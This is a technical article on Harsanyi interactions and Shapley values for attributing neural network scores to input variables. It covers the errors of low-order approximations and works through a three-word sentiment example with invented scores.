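# Harsanyi interactions and Shapley values for explaining neural network outputs, and when low-order approximations hold

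## How a model's score is divided among its inputs

Harsanyi interactions and Shapley values are two related ways to explain a number that a neural network computes, such as the score a sentiment classifier gives to a film review. Both come from cooperative game theory, the part of economics that studies what groups of players can earn together and how they might share it. For a neural network, the players are the parts of the input and the earnings are the network's score. Harsanyi interactions assign an amount to every combination of parts, and these amounts add up exactly to the score. Shapley values combine these into one amount per part.

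Shapley values are far easier to read than the full set of Harsanyi interactions, since a text of twenty words has twenty Shapley values but more than a million combinations of words. They also lose information, and the amount depends on how strongly the parts of the input act in combination. This varies between networks and inputs, and researchers have to establish it by proof or measurement.

### Masking and the value function

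To divide a model's score, an experimenter first splits the input into pieces that they can individually keep or hide, called input variables. An input variable can be a word, a token (the word or word fragment that a language model processes as one unit), a sentence, a patch of an image, or a feature inside the network. N is the set of all input variables, and n is their number.

Masking a variable means hiding it by replacing its value with a neutral one. Models generally need a replacement value because most cannot process an input with missing values, as Lundberg and Lee noted in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). For example, in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), Li and Zhang masked a column of a data table by filling in its average over the dataset, and a pixel of a handwritten digit by setting it to zero. A masked state is an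 input with some variables kept and the rest masked. The value function v(S) is the network's score on the masked state that keeps only the variables in S, so v(N) is the score on the intact input and v(∅) is the score with every variable masked.

The score has to be a single number. For a classifier, Li and Zhang use the log odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to it. Log odds are zero when p is one half, positive above that and negative below. The substitute and the score together define the value function, and Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, consider the choice of value function the most significant decision in the procedure.

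Suppose a review contains the phrase "never fails to impress". We keep or mask each of the words "never", "fails" and "impress" and leave the rest of the review fixed, which gives 2³ = 8 states. The table lists an invented score for each state, in log odds that the review is positive. The right-hand column is calculated from these scores, as explained below.

| Words kept (S) | Score v(S) | Interaction I(S) |
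|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | |
| never | −1 | −1 |
| fails | −2 | −2 |
| impress | 2 | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 | 4 |
| never, impress | −1 | −2 |
| fails, impress | −1 | −1 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 3 |

With all three words present, the score is 3, which means a probability of about 95 percent that the review is positive. With only "fails" present, the score is −2, or about 12 percent. This is roughly how a competent reader of English would judge the words, since "never" and "fails" are each discouraging alone but mildly encouraging together.

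### Harsanyi interactions

If words simply added up, "never fails" would score −1 − 2 = −3. It scores 1. The pair has brought in 4 points that neither word brings by itself, and this surplus is the pair's Harsanyi interaction. For any non-empty set S of variables the definition is

I(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T),

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The formula adds the score of S, subtracts the scores of all sets with one variable fewer, adds back those with two fewer, and continues with alternating signs down to the empty set. For one variable it gives v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of restoring that variable to a blank input. For two it gives v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). For the three words together it gives

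3 − (1 − 1 − 1) + (−1 − 2 + 2) − 0 = 3.

The order of an interaction is the number of variables in S, so the example has three interactions of order one, three of order two and one of order three.

The alternating signs are easier to understand if one computes the interactions from the bottom up, as Dehez (2015) does in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*. The calculation starts with the single variables. A pair's interaction is its score minus whatever its single variables already account for. A triple's interaction is its score minus whatever the pairs and single variables inside it account for, and the same rule applies to larger groups. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) similarly describes an interaction as the additional benefit of a group's collaboration over what its members achieve alone or in smaller groups. An interaction can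 be negative. For example, the scores of "never" and "impress" alone add up to 1, but together they score −1, so their interaction is −2.

Since each interaction is a remainder, adding them back up must restore the scores:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ over all non-empty T ⊆ S of I(T).

To prove that v(S) is the sum of I(T) over all T inside S, we extend the formula for I to the empty set, where it gives I(∅) = v(∅), and substitute it into the sum. Each score v(U) then appears once for every T that lies between U and S, with a plus sign if T has an even number of variables beyond U and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If S has m more variables than U, the coefficients of v(U) add up to (1 − 1)^m. That is zero whenever m is positive, so every score cancels except v(S). Mathematicians call this step Möbius inversion, which is why some papers call the interactions Möbius coefficients. Others call them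 dividends or synergies. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) first subtracts v(∅) from every score, which removes the constant from the formula.

The formula holds for every masked state, not only the full input. With only "never" and "impress" unmasked, it gives 0 − 1 + 2 − 2 = −1, which matches the table. For the whole phrase, the single words together contribute −1, the pairs +1 and the triple +3.

An interaction therefore behaves like a logical AND. It counts towards the score only when all its variables are present, so masking any one of them removes it. Li and Zhang give the example "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together may push a network towards the meaning "beginner", but neither word has that effect alone.

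Li and Zhang warn against concluding too quickly that the network has learned a rule for each large interaction, because the decomposition might be only a mathematical transformation of the scores. Any table of 2ⁿ scores can be decomposed exactly, since the constant and the interactions are also 2ⁿ numbers and each set can be computed from the other. The eight scores in the invented example decompose exactly even though no network produced them. Exactness alone is therefore not evidence about how a network works. Evidence has to come from something the algebra does not guarantee, such as most interactions being close to zero or the same ones recurring across different inputs.

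### The Shapley value

The full list of interactions is exact but impractically long for most inputs. Ten variables have 1,023 interactions, and twenty have 1,048,575. Shapley values reduce the list to one number per variable.

Imagine that the variables arrive one at a time, in random order, on an input where everything starts out masked. Each arrival changes the score, and the change is that variable's marginal contribution. The Shapley value φ(i) is the average of variable i's marginal contributions over all n! orders:

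φ(i) = Σ over all S ⊆ N without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. The example has six orders. "Never" comes first in two of them and contributes −1 each time. It contributes 3 when only "fails" comes before it and −3 when only "impress" does. It comes last in the remaining two orders and contributes 4 each time. The average of these six contributions, its Shapley value, is 1. The same calculation gives 0.5 for "fails" and 1.5 for "impress".

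There is a simpler route to these numbers, through the interactions. When a variable arrives, the score changes by exactly those interactions that the new arrival completes, meaning the ones whose other members are already there. In any given order, each interaction thus goes entirely to whichever of its members arrives last. Over all orders, every member of a set S is last equally often. On average, then, each receives an equal share:

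φ(i) = Σ over all S containing i of I(S) / |S|.

"Never" therefore receives its own −1, half of the 4 it shares with "fails", half of the −2 it shares with "impress", and a third of the 3 that all three words share, for a total of −1 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 1. "Fails" receives −2 + 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and "impress" receives 2 − 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

The usual argument for dividing the score this way is that four reasonable-sounding requirements, the Shapley axioms, leave no alternative:

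- Efficiency: the values of all variables add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: relabelling the variables relabels their values and changes nothing else, so two variables with interchangeable effects receive the same value.
- Dummy: a variable that changes the score by the same amount c, whatever else is present, receives c. If it never changes the score, it receives zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each variable's value is the sum of its values under those two.

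Shapley used three axioms. Later writers split one of them into efficiency and dummy, as Enouen and Liu explain in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*.

The axioms force equal shares. Suppose a value function equals c when all the variables in some set S are present and zero otherwise. Variables outside S never change the score, so by the dummy axiom they receive nothing. The members of S are interchangeable, so by symmetry they receive equal amounts. By efficiency those amounts add up to c, so each member receives c/|S|. The inversion formula writes any value function as a constant plus a sum of such functions, one for each nonempty set S, with c equal to I(S). The constant adds nothing to any variable's share, and additivity lets the shares from the other functions be summed. This gives the formula above, and no other division satisfies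 all four axioms.

There is less agreement on whether the axioms suit the explanation of models. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the axioms govern only how the score is shared once v has been chosen. They don't help with choosing v, and no sharing rule can make up for a bad choice. In their view, efficiency is the axiom that really matters, because it ties the explanation to the score being explained. But efficiency also holds for any rule that divides each interaction among its members in non-negative proportions that add up to one. For example, a linguist might give "never" more than half of the interaction of 4 between "never" and "fails", because "never" reverses "fails". The eight scores contain no evidence for or against that choice, and the equal split is a convention for cases where there is no reason to favor one input over another.

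Attributions also need not satisfy efficiency. Enouen and Liu describe the Banzhaf value, which averages a variable's marginal contributions over all subsets of the other variables with equal weight. Each member of S then receives I(S)/2^(|S|−1) instead of I(S)/|S|. The three words would get 0.75, 0.25 and 1.25, which add up to 2.25 and leave 0.75 of the score of 3 unassigned.

### From bargaining to SHAP

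Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953. According to Dehez, Shapley was originally asking what a player could reasonably expect from taking part in a game. John Harsanyi introduced the dividend in 1959, though papers on neural networks commonly cite his *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963) for it. Harsanyi showed that dividing each dividend equally among the members of its group gives the Shapley value. Shapley's 1953 derivation had already used this equal division.

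The Shapley value moved into statistics and machine learning gradually. Enouen and Liu trace its use there to researchers in the 1980s who averaged each predictor's contribution to a regression over all orderings of the predictors without recognizing the connection to Shapley. Starting in 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the value to the predictions of trained models. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, which introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and usable software, made it popular. Enouen and Liu call it the most popular and best-studied explanation method today.

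Lundberg and Lee proposed to regard an explanation as a model in its own right, a simple one that stands in for the complicated one. Their explanation model has the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if variable i is present and 0 if it is masked. This is a first-order approximation: a constant plus one number for each variable that remains, with no terms for combinations. They showed that six existing methods produce explanations of this form, among them LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's scores on masked versions of the input.

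They then asked for three properties. Local accuracy requires g to equal the network's score on the full input. Missingness requires a variable absent from the original input to receive zero. Consistency requires that a variable's number not fall if the model changes so that the variable's marginal contributions rise or stay the same in every masked state. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three.

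The same paper gives a way to compute them by regression. One fits g to the scores of the masked states by weighted least squares, where a state that keeps s of the n variables has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n,s) · s · (n − s) ],

and C(n,s) is the number of subsets of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full input, which forces g to be exact on both. Between those extremes it favors states that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. With ten variables, a state that keeps nine has 70 times the weight of one that keeps five.

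### What the three numbers predict

If we treat the Shapley values in the example as an explanation model, we can predict the score for every masked state by adding up the values of the words that remain.

| Words kept | Actual score | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | 1 |
| fails | −2 | 0.5 |
| impress | 2 | 1.5 |
| never, fails | 1 | 1.5 |
| never, impress | −1 | 2.5 |
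| fails, impress | −1 | 2 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 3 |

The infinite weight on two of the inputs forces their predictions to be exact. For "never" alone, the prediction is +1 but the score is −1, and the sign is also wrong in three other rows. With three variables, the six remaining states all have the same weight, and no other three numbers that add up to 3 would give a smaller total squared error on them. An explanation that only adds up one number per variable cannot represent the 4 points that "never" and "fails" contribute only as a pair.

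Suppose a second model scores every review by adding 1 for "never", 0.5 for "fails" and 1.5 for "impress", with no interactions. Its Shapley values are identical to the first model's, so someone who sees only those three numbers cannot tell whether "never" reverses the meaning of "fails" or always adds 1 to the score.

None of this violates local accuracy as Lundberg and Lee define it, since that property concerns only the full input. The values 1, 0.5 and 1.5 correctly divide the score of 3 among the three words. But people also use attributions to judge what would happen if the input were different. An editor who sees 0.5 next to "fails" might expect deleting the word to have little effect, yet the score would drop from 3 to −1. So before asking whether one number per variable is enough, one has to decide whether the explanation must be right only for the full input or also for versions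 with parts removed.

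## What is gained and lost by dropping high-order interactions

Computing every Harsanyi interaction of an input with n variables takes 2ⁿ runs of the network, one for each masked state. With 40 variables, that is about a trillion runs. To reduce the number of runs, most practical methods ignore interactions above some small order, assuming they are zero or close to it. If the assumption is wrong, the size of the error depends on how the method drops the higher orders and on the masked states for which the explanation must be accurate.

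### How the assumption saves evaluations

If variables do not interact, adding a given variable changes the score by the same amount whichever others are present. That amount is its Shapley value. We can measure it by restoring the variable to a blank input, which gives its effect alone, v({i}) − v(∅), or by deleting it from the full input, which gives its removed-last effect, v(N) − v(N∖{i}). We can therefore compute all n Shapley values from the blank input and the n single-variable inputs, which takes n + 1 evaluations instead of 2ⁿ. For twenty variables, that is 21 instead of more than a million.

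When variables interact, the two effects differ. The effect of i alone is only I({i}), while the effect of removing i from the full input is the sum of every interaction that includes i, each counted in full. In the three-word example, "never" alone lowers the score by 1, but deleting it from the full phrase lowers the score by 4.

Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, describe a family of values that connects the two. Keep each of the other variables independently with probability p, and take the average effect of adding variable i:

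e(i, p) = Σ over all S containing i of p^(|S|−1) · I(S).

The factor p^(|S|−1) is the probability that all the other members of S are present. At p = 0 the formula gives the effect of i alone, and at p = 1 it gives the removed-last effect. The average of p^(|S|−1) over all p between 0 and 1 is 1/|S|, so averaging e(i, p) over p gives the Shapley value. For "never", e is −1 + 2p + 3p², which rises from −1 at p = 0 to 4 at p = 1 and averages to a Shapley value of 1.

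If no interaction exceeds order two, e(i, p) is a straight line in p, and the average height of a straight line is the midpoint between its ends. The Shapley value is then exactly

φ(i) = ½ [v({i}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(N) − v(N∖{i})].

This takes 2n + 2 evaluations: the blank input, the full input, each variable alone and each variable removed. Twenty variables need 42.

Interactions of order three and above make the line curved. The midpoints for the three words are 1.5, 1 and 2, while the Shapley values are 1, 0.5 and 1.5. Each midpoint is 0.5 too high because it includes half of the triple's 3 points, while the Shapley value includes a third.

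A variable can interact with others even if it has the same effect alone as it does when all the others are present. For example, "impress" adds 2 points alone and 2 points when all the other words are present, but it adds only 1.25 points on average if we keep each of the other words with probability one half.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove a related shortcut that the SHAP software manual had already mentioned. The method restores the variables one at a time in any order, repeats this in the reverse order, and averages each variable's two contributions. Any other variable j comes before i in exactly one of the two passes, so i receives half of the pair's interaction. If there are no interactions above order two, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values from only 2n different masked states.

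The shortcut fails on the three-word example because the example contains a third-order interaction. The order "never", "fails", "impress" and its reverse together give 1.5 for "never", −0.5 for "fails" and 2 for "impress". The order "fails", "never", "impress" and its reverse give 0 for "never", 1 for "fails" and 2 for "impress". Two such runs can disagree only if there is an interaction of order three or higher, so a disagreement shows that the assumption is false, and checking for one takes little computation.

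Similar reasoning helps when Shapley values are estimated from a random sample of masked states. For each state drawn, many implementations of Lundberg and Lee's regression also evaluate its complement, which keeps exactly the variables that the drawn state masks. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that this paired sampling gives the same estimates as fitting a model with a term for every pair of variables, although the regression contains no such terms. The result holds for every value function, including those with high-order interactions.

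Fumagalli and colleagues also fit models with explicit terms for pairs, triples or any other chosen sets, then divide each fitted term equally among its members. Adding these terms made their Shapley estimates more accurate for the same number of evaluations. With all 2ⁿ masked states, the procedure gives the exact Shapley values whichever terms the model includes, so the low-order model affects only how many samples a good estimate needs. Shapley values can therefore be estimated precisely even where a sum of them predicts the score badly.

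### The error when higher orders exist

*ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) uses the midpoint formula as an explanation method in its own right. The midpoints generally do not add up to the score being divided. In the three-word example they add up to 4.5, though the score is 3. ESENSC corrects this by spreading the difference equally, subtracting 0.5 from each word's midpoint, which gives 1, 0.5 and 1.5, the exact Shapley values. With three words, ESENSC's 2n + 2 evaluations and the exact computation's 2ⁿ both equal 8. From four variables on, ESENSC needs fewer evaluations, but its results may differ from the exact Shapley values.

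The authors bound its error for each variable:

|ESENSC(i) − φ(i)| ≤ ½ · Σ over all S with 3 ≤ |S| ≤ n − 1 of |I(S)|.

The sum omits interactions of orders one and two because the midpoint formula handles them exactly. It also omits the interaction of all n variables because the equal correction happens to divide it correctly. The proof gives the exact weight of every other interaction. Variables outside an interaction also receive part of the error. With twenty variables, an interaction of order ten raises the values of its ten members, relative to their Shapley values, by a fifth of the interaction's size each, and lowers the values of the other ten by the same amount.

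As a result, a variable that never lowers the score can receive a negative value. Hiraki and colleagues construct a four-variable example where such a variable receives −0.05.

The bound holds only if every variable has some effect either alone or when deleted from the full input. ESENSC gives zero to a variable that has neither effect, so that irrelevant variables receive nothing, but a relevant variable can also have neither. For example, suppose that in the phrase "hardly worth seeing", "worth" and "seeing" together add 1 point to a review's score, "hardly" cancels that point, and no other combination has any effect. The word "worth" has no effect alone, and deleting it from the full phrase doesn't change the score. ESENSC gives zero to all three words, while their Shapley values are −1/3 for "hardly" and 1/6 for each of the others.

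In experiments on tabular data, ESENSC came close to the exact Shapley values and was often closer than popular sampling methods. The main test used California house prices, with a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees. That dataset has only eight real features, so the larger tests included random noise features, which should contribute few interactions to a well-trained model. A second test, on credit data, used 6 to 16 real features and had similar results. Exact values were infeasible to compute beyond 16 features, so the experiments with up to 512 features show that ESENSC is fast at that size, but not that it is accurate.

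### Pruning as a typical use

Researchers often drop high-order interactions when pruning a model, which means removing parts of it, or parts of its input, so that it runs with less computation. They need to rank the parts by importance, and exact Shapley values take too much computation.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. One layer of GPT-2 has 12 heads, which form 4,096 subsets, but only 78 of these are single heads or pairs. The ranking uses a Shapley value cut off after order two, which adds a head's own interaction to half of each pair interaction involving that head. The paper defends this cutoff for systems where higher-order interactions are weak or mostly reflect redundancy, and it reports negative interactions among triples of heads.

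Redundancy is a weaker reason to drop high-order interactions than small size, because a negative interaction can be large. A head's cut-off value omits a third of every triple interaction that includes the head. If those interactions are negative, the cut-off value overstates the head's importance. The ranking of heads stays correct only if the omitted amounts are similar for all heads or small compared with the gaps between their values. In the three-word example, the cut-off values are 0, −0.5 and 0.5. Each is 1 point too low, so the ranking is still correct.

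Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalPrune*, go further and drop pairs as well. They prune visual tokens, the pieces into which a vision-language model divides an image. A lemma in their paper assumes that a token's marginal contribution changes by at most ε for each other token present:

| [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] − [v({i}) − v(∅)] | ≤ ε · |S|.

Their proof divides by the number of tokens N once too often, so it understates the error in treating a token's effect alone as its Shapley value. They conclude that this error is at most about ε however many tokens there are, but it can reach ε(N − 1)/2, because an average of (N − 1)/2 other tokens come before token i in a random order. One of the models they tested uses 1,296 visual tokens per image, which makes the limit about 650ε. Interactions that look negligible individually can then add up to more than the token's own effect.

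The method's actual scores start from a gradient computed with the whole image present, which is closer to the effect of removing a token from the full image than to the effect of that token alone. With 128 of the 1,296 tokens, the model kept 88.8 percent of its benchmark performance, more than with any competing method in the same test. This is good evidence that the ranking works for pruning, but it does not test the lemma, because a ranking can be good enough for pruning and still differ from the Shapley ranking.

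### How small interactions add up

The simplest way to drop high orders is truncation: compute the interactions up to order k, keep their values and leave out the rest. The truncated score is

v_k(S) = v(∅) + Σ over all non-empty T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ k of I(T).

The inversion formula says that v(S) is the same sum without the limit on |T|. Subtracting one from the other leaves exactly the omitted interactions, so

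|v(S) − v_k(S)| ≤ Σ over all T ⊆ S with |T| > k of |I(T)|.

The two sides are equal if all the omitted interactions have the same sign. Otherwise some of them cancel and the error is smaller.

Dropping high-order interactions can cause a large error even when each one is small, because there are so many of them. Twenty variables have 1,048,365 interactions of order three or higher. Suppose each has a size of only 0.001 in log odds, far too small for a researcher to call salient. If all have the same sign, leaving them out changes the score of the full input by about 1,048 points. If the signs are random and independent, the typical error is about 1 point, which is still enough to move a probability from 50 to 73 percent. Showing that the omitted interactions are negligible therefore requires adding them up or testing the predictions directly, not just listing the largest interactions.

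Truncation is most reliable on heavily masked inputs. A state that keeps ten of the twenty variables contains only 968 of the omitted interactions, and a state that keeps one or two contains none. A truncated Taylor series similarly approximates a function well near one point and often badly farther away. Here that point is the blank input, and the unmasked input, which people usually want explained, is the farthest from it.

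Truncation can fail badly when evidence is redundant. Suppose any one of twenty striped patches is enough for a classifier to recognize a tiger, so the score is 1 if any patch is visible and 0 if all are masked. Every interaction of odd order is +1 and every interaction of even order is −1. For the full image, truncation at order one predicts a score of 20, at order two −170 and at order three 970, while the true score is 1. The Shapley values correctly give each patch 1/20.

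Yu (2025), in *Model Interpretability*, uses the two-variable version to warn about methods that change one feature at a time. Either variable is sufficient, so removing just one has no effect, and such a method would assign both zero importance, although each has a Shapley value of one half.

### Truncation is different from the best fit

We can also get a simple explanation by fitting its numbers so that its predictions come as close as possible to the network's scores. The fitted numbers then absorb part of the higher-order effects. The table compares three first-order approximations of the three-word example, with the average score as a baseline. The last column gives the sum of squared errors over all eight masked states.

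| Approximation | Constant | never | fails | impress | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation at order one | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 37 |
| Shapley values | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 32 |
| Least squares over all eight states | −1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 16.5 |
| Average score for every state | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.875 |

Truncation and the Shapley values both do worse than the baseline, which ignores the words. Truncation is exact on the four states with at most one word, and the Shapley values are exact on the blank and the full phrase. The least-squares fit is not exact on any state, but its errors are smaller overall.

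The least-squares coefficients for the words are their Banzhaf values. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman published this result in 1992, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a short alternative proof. Across all the masked states, the presence of one word is uncorrelated with the presence of any other, so the best coefficient for "never" is the average score of the four states that contain it, 0.5, minus the average score of the four that don't, −0.25. The difference, 0.75, is also the unweighted average of the word's four marginal contributions, which is its Banzhaf value. In the family described by Marichal and Mathonet, the Banzhaf value is the member with p = ½.

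Marichal and Mathonet also give the best fit for any order k in terms of the Harsanyi interactions. Every interaction above order k changes the coefficients of the smaller sets inside it, so fitting singles and pairs together and then deleting the pairs does not give the best first-order fit.

### Which masked states count

The Shapley values are also a best fit, but one that uses the weights in Lundberg and Lee's regression and must match the network's output exactly on the blank and full inputs. Abraham Charnes and colleagues had already derived the Shapley value from a weighted fit of this kind in 1988. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) gives a useful history of the result but prints the weight inverted, so implementing its version will not produce Shapley values.

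The weights have a large practical effect. With ten variables, there are 1,022 masked states between the blank and the full input. The 20 states that keep either one or nine variables carry 39 percent of the total weight in the Shapley fit, but only 2 percent in the unweighted fit, where states that keep about half of the variables carry most of the weight. With twenty variables, 88 percent of all masked states keep between 7 and 13.

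With three variables, the Shapley fit weights all partly masked phrases equally, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values in the table differ only because the Shapley fit must be exact on the blank and full phrases. The unweighted Banzhaf fit is off by 1 point on the blank phrase and 1.75 on the full phrase.

Faigle and Grabisch prove that every value that depends linearly on v solves some least-squares problem. Being a best linear fit therefore does not set a value apart unless one also specifies the masked states it fits. There is good reason to use Shapley values to divide the full score among the words, but the Banzhaf values with their constant are better for predicting the score when a random half of the words is missing.

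### Dividing the variance by order

The least-squares view leads to a natural measure of how much each order matters. We record each variable as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is masked, instead of 1 and 0. For every set S we then multiply the numbers of its members together. Over all masked states, the products for different sets are uncorrelated. If we write v as a weighted sum of these products, its variance is the sum of the squared weights, without the weight for the empty set. The weights are the Fourier coefficients of v, and we can calculate them from the interactions:

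c(S) = Σ over all T that contain S of I(T) / 2^|T|.

For "never", this gives −1/2 + 4/4 − 2/4 + 3/8 = 0.375, half its Banzhaf value. The full set of coefficients for the example is below.

| Order | Fourier coefficients | Sum of squares | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never 0.375; fails 0.125; impress 0.625 | 0.547 | 21% |
| 2 | never–fails 1.375; never–impress −0.125; fails–impress 0.125 | 1.922 | 74% |
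| 3 | all three words 0.375 | 0.141 | 5% |

The faithfulness (R²) of the best fit of order k is the sum of the shares of orders up to k, a result that Marichal and Mathonet derive in a more general form. In this example, the best first-order approximation explains 21 percent of the variance and the best second-order approximation explains 95 percent. Almost all of the improvement comes from the pair "never" and "fails".

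Truncating at order two explains only 57 percent. It gives the exact score on seven of the eight states but predicts 0 for the full phrase, where the score is 3. The best second-order fit spreads this error evenly, so it is off by 0.375 on every state.

An approximation can have a high R² over random masked states and still have a large error on the full input. An interaction of order ten is present in only one of every 1,024 masked states. If it adds 5 points, it contributes about 0.024 to the variance, a tenth of what a single word worth 1 point contributes, but it still adds all 5 points on the full input. R² can also be low when errors are rare. In the tiger example, a constant prediction of 1 is wrong on just one state in a million, but its R² is essentially zero because the score has hardly any variance to explain.

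The orders in a variance table also differ from the orders of Harsanyi interactions. A single Harsanyi interaction of order ten has Fourier coefficients at every order from one to ten, and about two thirds of its variance is at orders four, five and six. A small share of variance at high orders therefore means that a low-order fit predicts the network's output well on typical masked states, but the high-order Harsanyi interactions may still be large.

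### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of what each Shapley value leaves out. The method treats the masked states as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, where an edge connects two states that differ in one variable. The number on each edge is the change in the score when that variable is restored. To examine variable i, the method keeps the numbers on the edges where i changes and sets all the others to zero.

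If i does not interact with anything, its edges all have the same number, and a value function that depends only on i reproduces the whole pattern. If i does interact, no value function reproduces the pattern exactly, and least squares gives the closest one. The Shapley value of i is this function's score for the full input minus its score for the blank input. The remaining mismatch on the edges is the Shapley residual, which is zero exactly when i takes part in no interactions.

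For each of the three words, we can divide the length of the residual vector by the length of the vector of the word's marginal contributions. The ratio is 0.69 for "never", 0.71 for "fails" and 0.44 for "impress". A variable that raises the score when some partner is present and lowers it equally when the partner is absent would have a ratio of 0.71. So the ratio for "fails" is about what we would expect from a word with no consistent effect of its own.

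In one of the paper's examples, a model uses light level and time of day to predict whether an office is occupied. For one input, the average prediction was 0.24 with neither feature known. Knowing only the light level raised it by 0.16, to 0.40. But when the hour was already known, adding the light level lowered the prediction by 0.24, from 0.25 to 0.01. The Shapley value of light is the average of +0.16 and −0.24, which is −0.04. Someone who saw only this number would probably conclude that light hardly mattered, but the large residual indicates that it did.

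Residuals can also be computed for sets of variables. Kumar and colleagues consider the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with every variable equal to 1 and averaging zero. All three Shapley values are 1, but only x₂ and x₃ have nonzero residuals. The residual of the set {x₂, x₃} is zero, which means that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

The main drawback of an exact residual is that it requires all 2ⁿ evaluations, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 variables. The same evaluations are enough to compute every Harsanyi interaction. A residual is easier to read than a million interactions, but it does not show their order. A variable in one large pairwise interaction and a variable in one large ten-variable interaction both have nonzero residuals, though a second-order explanation would represent the pairwise interaction exactly and miss the other.

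### Sparse and low-order are different properties

An explanation can be simple in two ways, neither of which implies the other. Its interactions may be sparse, so that only a few are of notable size, or low-order, so that only small groups of variables interact.

Suppose a system accepts a twenty-word passphrase only if every word is present. The score has one nonzero interaction, of order twenty, which is as sparse as possible, but truncating at any lower order predicts that the full phrase has no effect. Now suppose every pair among twenty words interacts and no larger group does. There are 190 pair interactions, so the score is not sparse, but a second-order approximation is exact.

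If a score is low-order, we know in advance which interactions to measure, though there may be many of them. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If a score is sparse, there are few interactions to report, but we still have to find them. In the passphrase example, every masked state except the full input has a score of zero, so a researcher who samples masked states at random would almost certainly see no effect.

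Sparsity also depends on how we describe the score. The tiger example has over a million Harsanyi interactions of magnitude 1. If we instead start from the full image and record how the score changes as patches are masked, we need only one term, a drop of 1 when all twenty are masked. The highest order is twenty in both descriptions.

Finding only a few salient interactions does not show that one number per variable, or even one per pair of variables, is enough to explain a network's output. To show that, a study would also have to report the orders of those interactions and the combined effect of all interactions below its salience threshold.

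## Interaction indices that stop at a chosen order

An explanation of order two gives a number to every variable and every pair, but not to interactions among three or more variables. Truncation drops these larger interactions, so it predicts a score of 0 for the full phrase "never fails to impress" instead of 3. Most interaction indices divide them among the smaller groups they contain, but the indices differ in how they do this. In the three-word example, where the third-order effect is 3, one index adds 1 point to every pair and leaves the number for each single word unchanged, while another adds 1.5 points to every pair and lowers the number for each single word.

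### Why the Shapley axioms leave a choice

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the four Shapley axioms from single variables to groups. Additivity becomes linearity, which also requires the numbers to scale with the score. A variable that never changes the score must have no interactions, and efficiency covers the numbers for groups as well as single variables.

These axioms determine a unique index at order one, the Shapley value, but not at order two. Suppose the score is c when three words are all present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each pair receives the same number a and each word the same number b, and efficiency requires 3a + 3b = c. If the explanation leaves out pairs, b must be c/3. If it includes them, a can take any value as long as b = c/3 − a, so each index needs a further principle to determine the split.

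### Averaging a pair's interaction over contexts

The oldest of these indices, now called the Shapley interaction index (SII), measures how strongly a group interacts on average. Guillermo Owen proposed it for pairs in 1972. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch then extended it to larger groups, as Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal recount in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*.

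The Harsanyi interaction of a group S compares states where everything outside S is masked. We can make the same comparison while keeping some other set T of variables present:

Δ(S, T) = Σ over all L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(T ∪ L).

SII is a weighted average of this quantity over all possible T:

SII(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ N∖S of [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ(S, T).

The weights come from treating S as a single block that arrives at a random point among the other variables. "Never" and "fails" have an interaction of 4 when "impress" is masked and 7 when it is present, so their SII is the average, 5.5. In terms of Harsanyi interactions, SII(S) is the sum of I(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1) over all T that contain S. Each pair's SII is therefore its own interaction plus half of the triple's 3 points.

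*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derived the index from linearity, dummy, symmetry and a recursive axiom. For a pair, the recursive axiom defines the interaction as the Shapley value of one variable when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always masked. "Never" has a Shapley value of 3.5 points when "fails" is always present and −2 when it is always masked, so the interaction is again 5.5. Fujimoto and colleagues considered this axiom technical and "tailor-made". They replaced it with conditions on partnerships, groups that can be treated as a single player because their members have no effect until all are present.

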